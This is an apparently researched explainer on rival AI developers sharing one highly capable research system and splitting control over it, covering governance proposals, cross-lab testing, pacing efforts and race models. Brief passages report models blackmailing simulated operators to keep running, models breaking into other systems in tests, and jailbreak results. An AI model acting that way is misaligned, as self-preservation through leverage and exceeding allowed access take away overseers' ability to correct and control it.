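# Sharing a highly capable AI system between rival developers and dividing control over it

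## What would the two developers share, and what does dividing control mean?

A handful of companies, known as developers or labs, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They compete for customers, staff and chips, and they use their strongest models internally before selling access to them. In the arrangement considered here, two rival developers would instead share one AI system that is better at AI research than either company's best researchers, and would bind themselves so that neither could control it alone. No two developers have announced an agreement like this, so the case below is hypothetical.

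### The standard case

Developer A has trained a system that does AI research better than A's best staff. The system proposes experiments, writes the code for them, interprets the results and picks what to try next. Developer B is only a few months behind. The two agree that both will use A's system and that A will give up sole control of it.

The gap of a few months is an assumption. Outsiders could hardly measure the real gap, because developers have internal models more powerful than the ones they sell, as Mowshowitz (2026) discusses at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It is also unclear what A would give up until we distinguish the several things "control" can mean.

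A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, computers repeatedly give the model text and tasks, score its output, and adjust the weights slightly in the direction that would have scored better. When the model runs, chips use the weights to calculate an answer to a request, and the weights stay fixed. Training and running the model both require chips and data centres, which the field calls compute.

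A model's weights can be copied like any other file. Training a leading model is slow and very expensive, but anyone who gets the finished weights can run the model as well as its maker can, given enough chips. The number of chips limits how much work the system does. One set of weights can power thousands of agents at once, each an instance of the model that works through a long task by itself. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, according to company figures collected in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). If B received A's weights but owned a tenth of A's chips, it could run about a tenth as many agents.

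Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the work of building more capable AI, with less and less human labour. In June 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described its extreme form, in which each version of Claude, Anthropic's model, "could be built by the version before it, without human involvement" (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses the term more loosely in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), for a process that he says has already begun across the industry while people still run it. The looser sense is enough for the standard case, because A's system can determine how fast A moves even if it still needs people.

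### How a lead grows

A developer with a better chatbot sells more subscriptions, and its rivals catch up by hiring its staff and copying its methods. A system that does research also helps its developer build the next model. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes this loop in three steps: a more capable model supplies more research labour, the added labour increases total research effort, and the increased effort produces a more capable model.

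As an invented example, suppose B is three months behind A, and A's new system doubles A's pace. Three months later, B has built an equivalent system, but A has done what would once have been six months of work. B is still three months behind on the calendar, but the gap between the two companies' best systems has doubled to six months of work at the original pace, and it will keep widening if A's pace keeps rising. Now suppose instead that A shares the system on the first day and B has the chips to use it equally well. Both companies then work at the doubled pace, so the gap stays at three months of work at the original pace, which B could cover in six weeks. Sharing the system therefore stops the gap from widening, but to close it, A would also have to share what it learns.

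The doubling in this example understates how much labour A's system would be supplying. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, works through the arithmetic for Anthropic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She treats capability as the product of training compute and the efficiency gains that researchers find, so the growth rates of the two add. If *c* is growth from compute and *m* is growth from research, total growth is *c* + *m*. If compute grows no faster than before, doubling the total means raising *m* to 2*m* + *c*. That is three times its old value if the two began equal, and two and a half times if compute contributed half as much as research.

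Finding efficiency gains takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, research output is proportional to the square root of labour times compute, so with compute fixed, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up. Cotra allows for a research speed-up of two to three times, which would take four to nine times the labour. She guesses about ten times, because the easy ideas run out sooner when everyone works faster. Anthropic staff informally report a figure of about twelve. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have got the same speed-up by hiring any number of people. If she is right, B couldn't catch up with A by hiring either.

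The lead may not compound for long. Davidson thinks a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow the loop down later, although the speed-up so far rules out the strongest versions of that objection. A fixed delay also wouldn't by itself give A permanent dominance. To make the lead last, A would have to turn it into something B couldn't get three months later, such as the revenue to buy up the next generation of chips. Frontier developers (those at the leading edge) do expect something like this. Pistillo and colleagues quote company material predicting that an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself". Companies that believe this will race harder whether or not it is true.

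### Five powers

*Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control and accountability in frontier AI, describes a field with no single centre of control, in which several parties each hold a lever that the others lack. Control over one system comes apart in much the same way. It consists of at least five powers:

1. Holding the weights, meaning possession of a complete and usable copy.
2. Running the system, which includes choosing its tasks and how much compute each task gets.
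3. Modifying the system or training a successor, whether by adjusting the existing weights or by using the system to build a new model.
4. Deploying it to others, such as customers, a government or a third developer.
5. Stopping it, for one user or for everybody.

Of these powers, possession of the weights matters most, because a company that has them and enough chips can run, modify and deploy the system even if the contract forbids it, and nobody else can reliably stop that company's copy. Possession is also the hardest power to take back, since B can't prove that it has deleted every copy of a file. One possible answer is to encrypt the weights and split the key so that neither company can unlock them alone, which cryptographers call a threshold scheme.

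The third power matters most for recursive self-improvement. Suppose A and B agree on strict rules for the shared system, and A then uses its permitted hours on it to design a better one. If the agreement doesn't cover successors, A gains sole control of a stronger system without breaking any rule. An agreement that covers only the original weights could be obsolete within months.

Under joint control, certain actions need the consent of both developers. This works well for training a successor or selling access to a third party, but badly for stopping the system, because either developer could keep a dangerous system running by withholding consent. Letting each developer stop it alone would solve this, but B could then threaten to shut down A's research whenever the two disagreed about money. Decentralised control is the broader arrangement, in which several independent holders, perhaps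 including some outside both companies, each have part of the control and none can act alone. An outside holder could break a deadlock over stopping the system, but A and B would have to trust one more party.

Dividing control this way assumes that people in the two companies still make the decisions. Pistillo and colleagues find that people do still make those whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse, such as approving a costly training run, deploying a model or weakening the oversight of agents. But at Anthropic, automated monitors do most of the checking of agents' daily work. They flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff read about 50 of them. B's right to veto a modification would be of little use if neither company noticed the modification happening.

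### Access without control

Suppose A gives a thousand of B's researchers accounts on the system, which runs in A's data centres. They send it problems, and it returns designs, code and results. B can now use the best research system in the world, but A still has all five powers. A holds the only copy of the weights, decides how much compute B's requests get, trains the successor, chooses the other customers and can close B's accounts within hours. A could also read B's requests to track its research plans, or serve B a weaker version of the system without telling B.

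AI News reported a similar case in 2025, when Anthropic cut off an OpenAI team's access to Claude and accused OpenAI of breaking terms of service that forbid using Claude to improve rival products. OpenAI had access only as long as Anthropic chose to allow it. B would want A's system for the same use that Anthropic objected to, building a competing model.

### Neighbouring arrangements

A merger ends the rivalry and leaves one company holding all five powers under one management, as in a proposal published by Lawfare to combine a leading American lab with a leading Chinese one. In the standard case, A and B remain separate companies with separate owners, and each still has a reason to cheat the other. Cross-testing, in which rivals probe each other's models for safety problems, transfers none of the five powers, because the tester can only query the model for a limited time.

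If a developer publishes the weights instead of sharing them with one rival, anyone with enough compute has the first four powers and nobody has the fifth. Amodei has objected that developers then lose the ability to revoke access, update safeguards or prevent misuse. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) noted that supporters of open models see this loss of control as a strength, because no single company decides who may use them. Joint control is meant to prevent a monopoly while keeping the ability to stop the system.

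A pause restricts what developers do without changing who owns their systems. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause in June 2026, while in his September plan Amodei asks for a slower pace and explicitly doesn't ask anyone to halt training. Developers could pause without sharing a system, and A and B could share theirs while running it at full capacity. The third power would connect sharing to a pause, because a rule that neither company may train a successor without the other's consent lets either one impose a pause on both, at least for successors covered by the agreement.

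### How near the threshold is

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about one hour in March 2025. On METR's largely software tasks, the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, models will reach a working month, or about 160 hours, in roughly nine months.

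Estimates of how fast time horizons double are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation, while a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. At the current pace, an error that large would move the date when the horizon reaches a working month by a little over four months in either direction.

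In the standard case, A's system does considerably more than a month-long task with a checkable answer. Choosing a research direction takes judgement, and METR's results there are much weaker. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff rated none of them useful, although the newest models had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. Company data also show limits. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided and failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that extrapolating METR's trend at an 80% success rate gives a time horizon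 33 times longer than the one OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times longer than Google's.

Yet systems that fall short of the threshold already speed up research considerably. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators access to internal data. According to Mowshowitz, their central estimate is that progress was twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the gain was probably due to AI. Readers can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In the standard case, A would be sharing with B the kind of system that produces this acceleration.

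Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's research and development work by the company's own measure, up from under 1% in February 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that people still set the company's research priorities, and gives March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher working under human supervision. None of this amounts to a system that outperforms its developer's best researchers across the whole job. Pistillo and colleagues write that frontier companies expect agents to develop their own successors, with no human direction or review, between 2027 and 2028. On that schedule, A and B would have at most about two years to negotiate before the standard case arrived.

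## What has been proposed, and what have rival developers done so far?

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that under certain conditions it would stop competing with a rival and start helping it. Executives and academics have since proposed international inspectors, merged laboratories and limits on the pace of progress. Developers have tested each other's models and signed joint statements, but no developer is known to have given a rival any say over its strongest system.

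### Stepping aside for a rival

In its Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI made the promise because it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

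Under this clause, B, the company that is behind, would give up its own work to help A, while A would keep the weights and the other four powers. The race would end because B had dropped out. That may be a good outcome if A deserves B's trust. If it doesn't, B would have no vote on successors, no way to stop the system, and no competing project to fall back on.

OpenAI would also be the one to decide whether the conditions hold, which means judging whether the rival shares its values, whether the rival is close, and whether OpenAI itself is closer. The Charter provides no outside review of that judgment and no penalty for getting it wrong. Frontier companies expect their agents to develop successors without human direction by 2027 or 2028, so someone could argue that a project with an even chance of success within two years already exists. But when the leaders are months apart and keep their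 best models to themselves, each can honestly believe it is ahead, in which case none of them steps aside.

OpenAI's board once considered merging with a rival. Reuters reported in November 2023 that the board, which had just fired chief executive Sam Altman, had asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei whether he would replace Altman and whether the two companies might merge. Amodei declined both. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who sat on the board, testified in 2025 that he had been very unhappy with the idea, and that practical obstacles raised by Anthropic had ended the discussion. The board considered the merger over a weekend while also dealing with a staff revolt, and Altman was back in his job within days.

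In April 2026, Altman set out five new principles for OpenAI in *Our principles* (2026). He promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but didn't mention the Charter clause in which OpenAI had promised to step aside. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer do so, but this is unclear because the clause was still on the Charter page of OpenAI's website in June.

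Altman did write that he expects periods in which OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" until they have solved serious safety problems. This commitment is weaker than the Charter's in that it has no trigger and OpenAI would go back to competing afterwards. It may suit the standard case better, because it doesn't require either company to give up its own project. He didn't say what the collaborators would share.

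Altman also wrote that power over superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could end up with a handful of companies or be "held in a decentralized way by people", and that he much prefers the latter. On his personal blog that month, he compared AGI to a ring of power that no one should have, and proposed sharing the technology with as many people as possible. OpenAI sells access to models it runs itself, so this mostly means more accounts, and OpenAI keeps all five powers. Altman adds that AI labs shouldn't make the key decisions alone and that democratic processes should have a part in them. That would affect control, but he names no decision that OpenAI would hand over.

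### Limits, inspectors and merged laboratories

Three years earlier, Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, had been more specific about shared limits in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They argued that the leading developers would need some degree of coordination and gave two examples of how to achieve it. Major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join, or the developers could agree, backed by a new organisation, to limit how much frontier AI capability grows each year.

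Under a growth limit, every company keeps its own weights and is restricted only in what it may train next. The limit could, for example, apply to METR's time horizons. A doubling every 3.6 months is roughly a tenfold increase per year. If the developers agreed on a fourfold increase instead, horizons would double every six months, and models starting from 27 hours would reach a working month in about fifteen months instead of nine. A limit on growth would be easier to apply than a ceiling on capability, because estimates of the doubling time have held up much better than estimates of the horizons themselves. The hard part would be the models that a developer keeps inside the company. If the limit covered only released models, A could comply while its internal system improved at full speed.

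The three founders also wanted an authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. It would cover any project above a certain level of capability or compute. Inspectors could examine systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed a model. The founders suggested tracking compute and energy use to find these projects. They would have exempted companies and open-source projects working well below the threshold, and they thought companies could start following parts of the scheme voluntarily before any government acted.

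Altman returned to these ideas at a staff meeting in October 2026. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that he described three ways the industry might develop superintelligence safely. 龙's *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路* gives a detailed account of that report in Chinese.

One path, which Altman leaned towards, is an international body like the IAEA that enforces safety standards. According to Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), developers could continue their research but would have to accept inspections and safety constraints once a model reached a set level of capability. The body would need the cooperation of every country that has a frontier developer.

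Another proposal is a single laboratory, which Altman called the "Demis plan" after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. About ten years ago, Hassabis suggested an institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory, that would either effectively merge the main AI companies or pool what they produce and supply new models to the participating countries. A merger would move all five powers to the new institution. If the companies only pooled their output, they could go on training separately, and it is unclear whether the countries would receive weights or just accounts.

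The last path is for one company to win. Altman named it the "Eliezer plan" after Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI safety. The first company to achieve recursive self-improvement would use the resulting wealth to take compute away from everyone else, or, in Altman's phrase, to melt its rivals' GPUs (the chips that run AI models). This is the extreme form of A buying up the next generation of chips to make a temporary lead permanent. The winner would hold all five powers over its own system and could also stop everyone else's. Altman said this was obviously bad and he included it only for completeness. Some employees took it as a dig at Anthropic, because Yudkowsky has ties to some of its central figures.

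Altman told staff that OpenAI would have to decide within a year which path to push for. He said that the inspectorate and the merged laboratory both require large-scale coordination, and that for now OpenAI cannot give ground to its competitors. A month earlier he had said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). His positions on competition and safety are compatible if all developers slow down together, but they conflict if OpenAI finds a problem only in its own model, since fixing it would mean giving ground.

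Others have proposed joint laboratories that cross borders. The proposal in Lawfare would merge American and Chinese efforts in one lab, though these are the rivals who would find a merger hardest. It also conflicts with the position of Amodei, who wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips, which a joint laboratory would need. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that countries outside the two leading powers pool money, talent and compute to build advanced AI of their own. This would divide control of the new AI among governments, but it would not divide control of A's system and would probably add another competitor.

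| Proposal | Who would hold the weights | What would need someone else's consent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter clause | The leading project | Nothing |
| Agreed limit on capability growth | Each developer, for its own models | Training a successor that exceeds the limit |
| International inspectorate | Each developer, for its own models | Wide deployment above the threshold |
| Merged laboratory | The new institution | Whatever its members reserve for a vote |
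| One company disables its rivals | The winner | Nothing |
| The standard case | Both developers, with neither able to act alone | Training successors and adding customers, at least |

In each of these proposals, the developers either keep their own models under outside rules or are absorbed into a larger organization. None has two private rivals stay in business and jointly control one system. An agreement between A and B would be easier to start, because they could sign it without waiting for every government with a frontier developer, but it would leave a third developer free to overtake them both.

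### What rivals have let each other do

OpenAI and Anthropic have gone furthest in giving each other access. In June and early July 2025, each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and both published the results in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, all of which were already on sale. The testers used the models through the developer API and did not receive the weights. Each company relaxed some of its models' safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

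In its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025), Anthropic wrote that o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse and were much more willing to help simulated users with plainly harmful requests, including some about drugs and biological weapons. Models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail their simulated operators to keep running.

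OpenAI's companion report found different weaknesses in Claude. On questions designed to make models invent facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far less often but made more errors. Claude followed its developer's instructions well when a user's request conflicted with them, but it was somewhat worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training).

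The exercise was useful because each company had tests that the other hadn't designed its models to pass, and each published unflattering results about itself. It did very little to establish joint control. If Anthropic had found something alarming in o3, it could have told OpenAI and the public, but it couldn't have made OpenAI withdraw the model. The tests also covered models already on sale, whereas the standard case concerns a research system that A may never sell. That same summer, Anthropic cut off an OpenAI team's access to Claude over its terms of service, which shows that a company can cooperate with a rival on safety tests and still restrict that rival's access to its models.

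News of safety talks among the leading companies came out in September 2026. The Associated Press reported that month that Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover such talks, while Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. A and B would need similar talks before they could agree on anything, but talks alone leave each company in full control of its models.

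### Who may slow the training of successors

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They shared the concern behind the standard case, that leading companies "could be close to automating AI research" and that nobody can predict well how much this will speed up progress. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which counts 1,224 signatures, OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement as companies.

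The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case this ever becomes necessary, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down now. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes what they want as an international framework that could throttle development. Such a framework would give governments a share in two of the five powers, training successors and stopping systems. Endorsing this in principle is a real concession for a developer, although the developer gives up nothing until somebody builds the framework and decides to use it.

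In a September 2026 letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI safety called on all the frontier labs to agree immediately on a framework for pacing AI development. They wrote that coordinated pacing is probably the only thing that can prevent a catastrophe. Such a framework would come closer to joint control than anything in the employees' statement. If A may not train beyond a certain point until B agrees that it's safe, B shares in the most important decision about A's next system, even without access to the current one.

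Company leaders were open to the general idea. That same month, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that executives and researchers were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously.

In October, Anthropic updated its safety roadmap and set 15 January 2027 as the date for its own policy on the pace of AI research, Huxiu reports. It reasoned that automated research could make capabilities grow faster than its ability to govern them. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation with five elements. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with employee-like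 access. The law would also set speed limits so that recursive self-improvement never becomes complete, and it would govern the pace of the leading developers as a group.

The speed limits bear most directly on the standard case, because they would constrain A's work on a successor even if its contract with B didn't mention successors. Amodei still rejects a complete halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits are large.

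Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic also delayed its latest model by six weeks. The company wanted time to develop better protections, and Amodei said he could extend the delay if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January. Accounts differ on what Anthropic delayed. CyberScoop, which published Johnson's article, summarised it as a delay to the release, while ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describe a delay to training. A late release costs a company sales, but its researchers can still use the model internally. For recursive self-improvement, a delay to training matters more because it postpones the more capable system itself.

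A six-week delay matters at the current pace. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they lengthen by about 30% in six weeks. Anthropic probably loses less progress than that, since its staff and agents can keep working on other things. Even so, a leading developer slowed down alone, which many in the industry had said no company could do. It is unclear how long it could continue. Anthropic set the length of the delay, will judge the results in January, and can resume whenever it likes. No rival had to agree to the delay or match it.

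Amodei argues for acting alone, through what he calls a "Race to the Top" that works mainly through hiring. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few candidates do this, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field.

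The spread of embedded evaluators fits his account fairly well. Anthropic committed to them in September 2026, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot that began in November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. But the White House asked for outside evaluation between those two events, so imitation may not be the whole explanation. A company can also copy a rival's safety practice without losing anything to that rival. If it gives the rival a veto over its next system, it accepts a disadvantage that a third company has good reason not to copy.

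### Auditors and a common standards body

The White House intervened with an accord, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. President Trump called it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but "super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that the signatories agreed to. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, with attention to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical threats. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check it again. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board should receive reports from all of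 them and make sure that the company fixes the problems they find. The companies should also make sure that their models don't break into other systems, which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had recently done or come close to doing during tests.

This arrangement divides authority inside each company. An engineer who wants to ignore a warning may have to get past an auditor and a board committee, and the committee could in principle insist on stopping a model. But all of these people work for the same company or under contract to it. Neither Google nor OpenAI gets a vote on what the other trains or deploys. The accord's only provision for cooperation between the rivals is a promise to meet regularly and work out standards and best practices.

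The accord created no legal requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves, and Basu (2026) summed up the terms similarly in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Deadlines followed in December. The companies are to hire external auditors by the end of that month, and board reviews and standards on internal controls are due in January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. If they meet these deadlines, A and B would each have an auditor in place before they began to negotiate.

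Anthropic and OpenAI may already have an evaluator in common. METR examined Anthropic's internal data in October and is one of the four groups in OpenAI's pilot. This gives METR knowledge that neither company has about the other, such as how much each one's agents speed up its research. METR can't simply pass that knowledge on. Anthropic redacted much of METR's most informative evidence to keep it from other developers. OpenAI also guards its information. 龙 reports that it fired three employees who worked on safety research because they had improperly shared information with an outside organisation, and that some of their colleagues doubted the company's commitment to safety as a result.

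OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up a joint body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. 龙 reports that it would support the evaluators embedded in each developer, ensure that safety practices are carried out, and set rules for reporting safety and security incidents. This resembles the voluntary first step that OpenAI's founders suggested in 2023.

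The companies disagree about whether the Authority should test models itself or leave the work to outside organisations. Whether the Authority gets any of the five powers depends on this choice. To run its own tests, it would need access to models from all three companies, ideally before their release. It would then be the first joint body of theirs able to run each member's unreleased systems, at least for a limited time and for one purpose. If outside organisations do the testing, the Authority writes standards and collects reports, and each company can go on negotiating access with the testers it prefers.

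In either case, someone would have to decide what happens when a model fails. The members could agree that a failed test blocks deployment, or that it blocks using the model to train a successor. Either rule would give the Authority a veto, and A and B could then choose it as the outside holder who breaks their deadlocks. Without such a rule, a developer could keep using a system that the Authority had found dangerous.

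Anthropic would give this kind of veto to the government. It has sent members of Congress a draft bill under which the Commerce Department could halt the training or use of a model that might cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. Developers would also have to undergo at least two independent safety assessments a year. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who both signed the White House accord, oppose such regulation. They argue that it would burden new developers too heavily and let established companies shape the rules in their own favour. If the bill passed, the government could stop a dangerous system even if A or B refused to. A and B would still have to settle the other four powers between themselves.

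## Why would the developer in the lead agree to share?

If A shares its best system, it gives up the chance to have that system to itself, so it will share only if it expects to end up better off than by racing. People usually argue that A might be better off sharing because a race is dangerous for everyone in it, including the winner.

### The race model

The best-known version of this argument is a small mathematical model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0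 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and A is ahead of B by an amount *Δ*. If A chooses safety *s*, B can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − *Δ*, and its chance of success is then roughly *s* − *Δ*. If B stays behind, A succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to B. B gains nothing by overtaking as long as *s* is at most *Δ*/*e*, so A picks that level, or complete safety if *Δ*/*e* is above 1. A therefore takes almost no precautions when its lead is tiny, and more as its lead grows.

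This is a problem for the standard case. If A shares its system with B and they keep racing, *Δ* shrinks towards zero and the race becomes more dangerous. In this model, sharing helps only if it also ends the race or makes the companies care less about which of them wins.

The table below applies the paper's formulas with *μ* = 1, meaning a team gains as much from dropping all precautions as from the widest possible lead in capability. The percentages are the chance of disaster.

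| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Nobody knows the real *μ* or *e*, so these aren't forecasts. But in the model, less enmity always lowers the risk, and having fewer teams usually does too. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. Surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, even their own, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners.

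OpenAI once hurried in much this way. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in early 2022 and held it back to do safety research. OpenAI had been considering a March 2023 release for a chat assistant, but in mid-November 2022 Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's project. He told staff to get a chatbot out as quickly as possible, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Anthropic spent about three years catching up, so its leaders know how far a developer can fall behind when it holds back alone.

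### What later models change

In the Armstrong model, a disaster hits every team equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes instead that the risk falls only on the developer that ignores safety. A's reason to share depends heavily on which assumption is closer to the truth, because if an accident at B would ruin only B, A has no reason to give anything up to make B more careful.

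*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that when the winner gains enough by being first, players race regardless of how large the shared catastrophe would be. This could happen if A expects B to deploy an equally risky system whatever A does. The catastrophe is then equally likely whether or not A holds back, so its size doesn't affect A's decision. A's restraint reduces the risk only if B also holds back, and the purpose of an agreement would be to secure restraint from both.

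The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh reach a more hopeful result in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) by letting firms react to each other. In their model, two firms advance until each decides to stop for good. If the risk is low compared with the profit from further progress, each keeps going whatever the other does. If the risk is high, each prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops too. Hassabis and Amodei described their positions this way in January 2026. Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused, and Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

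In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms stop by a definite point if each sees at once when the other has stopped. If they find out only after a delay, racing until disaster strikes becomes another possible equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes races more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose a safety level once and can't respond to what they later see. Fast detection isn't always good in Fudenberg and Koh's model either, because at middling levels of trust it can tempt each firm to wait until the other has stopped.

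The closest theoretical match to A's position is in Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where firms can change speed at any time and the leader may let its rival catch up. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1, and disaster becomes possible once the best system is ahead of it. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's. The result depends on the danger of racing, expressed as a single rate of disaster:

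- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not, because two level firms would lose more profit by slowing down together than they would gain in safety.
- Between that and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and restraint are equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does.

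In one of their examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the danger is set at 0.9. If the rival always races, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down until the rival catches up, and 0.3448 by racing at once. Slowing down earns only 1.5% less, but that is enough to keep the leader racing. If the leader instead expects the rival to slow down too after drawing level, it slows down and gives up its lead. It does this purely for profit, since the firms in the model don't care what a disaster does to anyone else. But when safety research is too far behind, the leader never stops racing.

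### An illustrative bargain

These models describe when a leader would slow down, but A and B would also have to agree on who gets what. The numbers in this example are invented. Sole control of the system is worth 100. Racing ends in catastrophe with probability 0.2 and sharing with probability 0.08, and a catastrophe leaves both companies with nothing. If they race and avoid catastrophe, A wins with probability 0.7.

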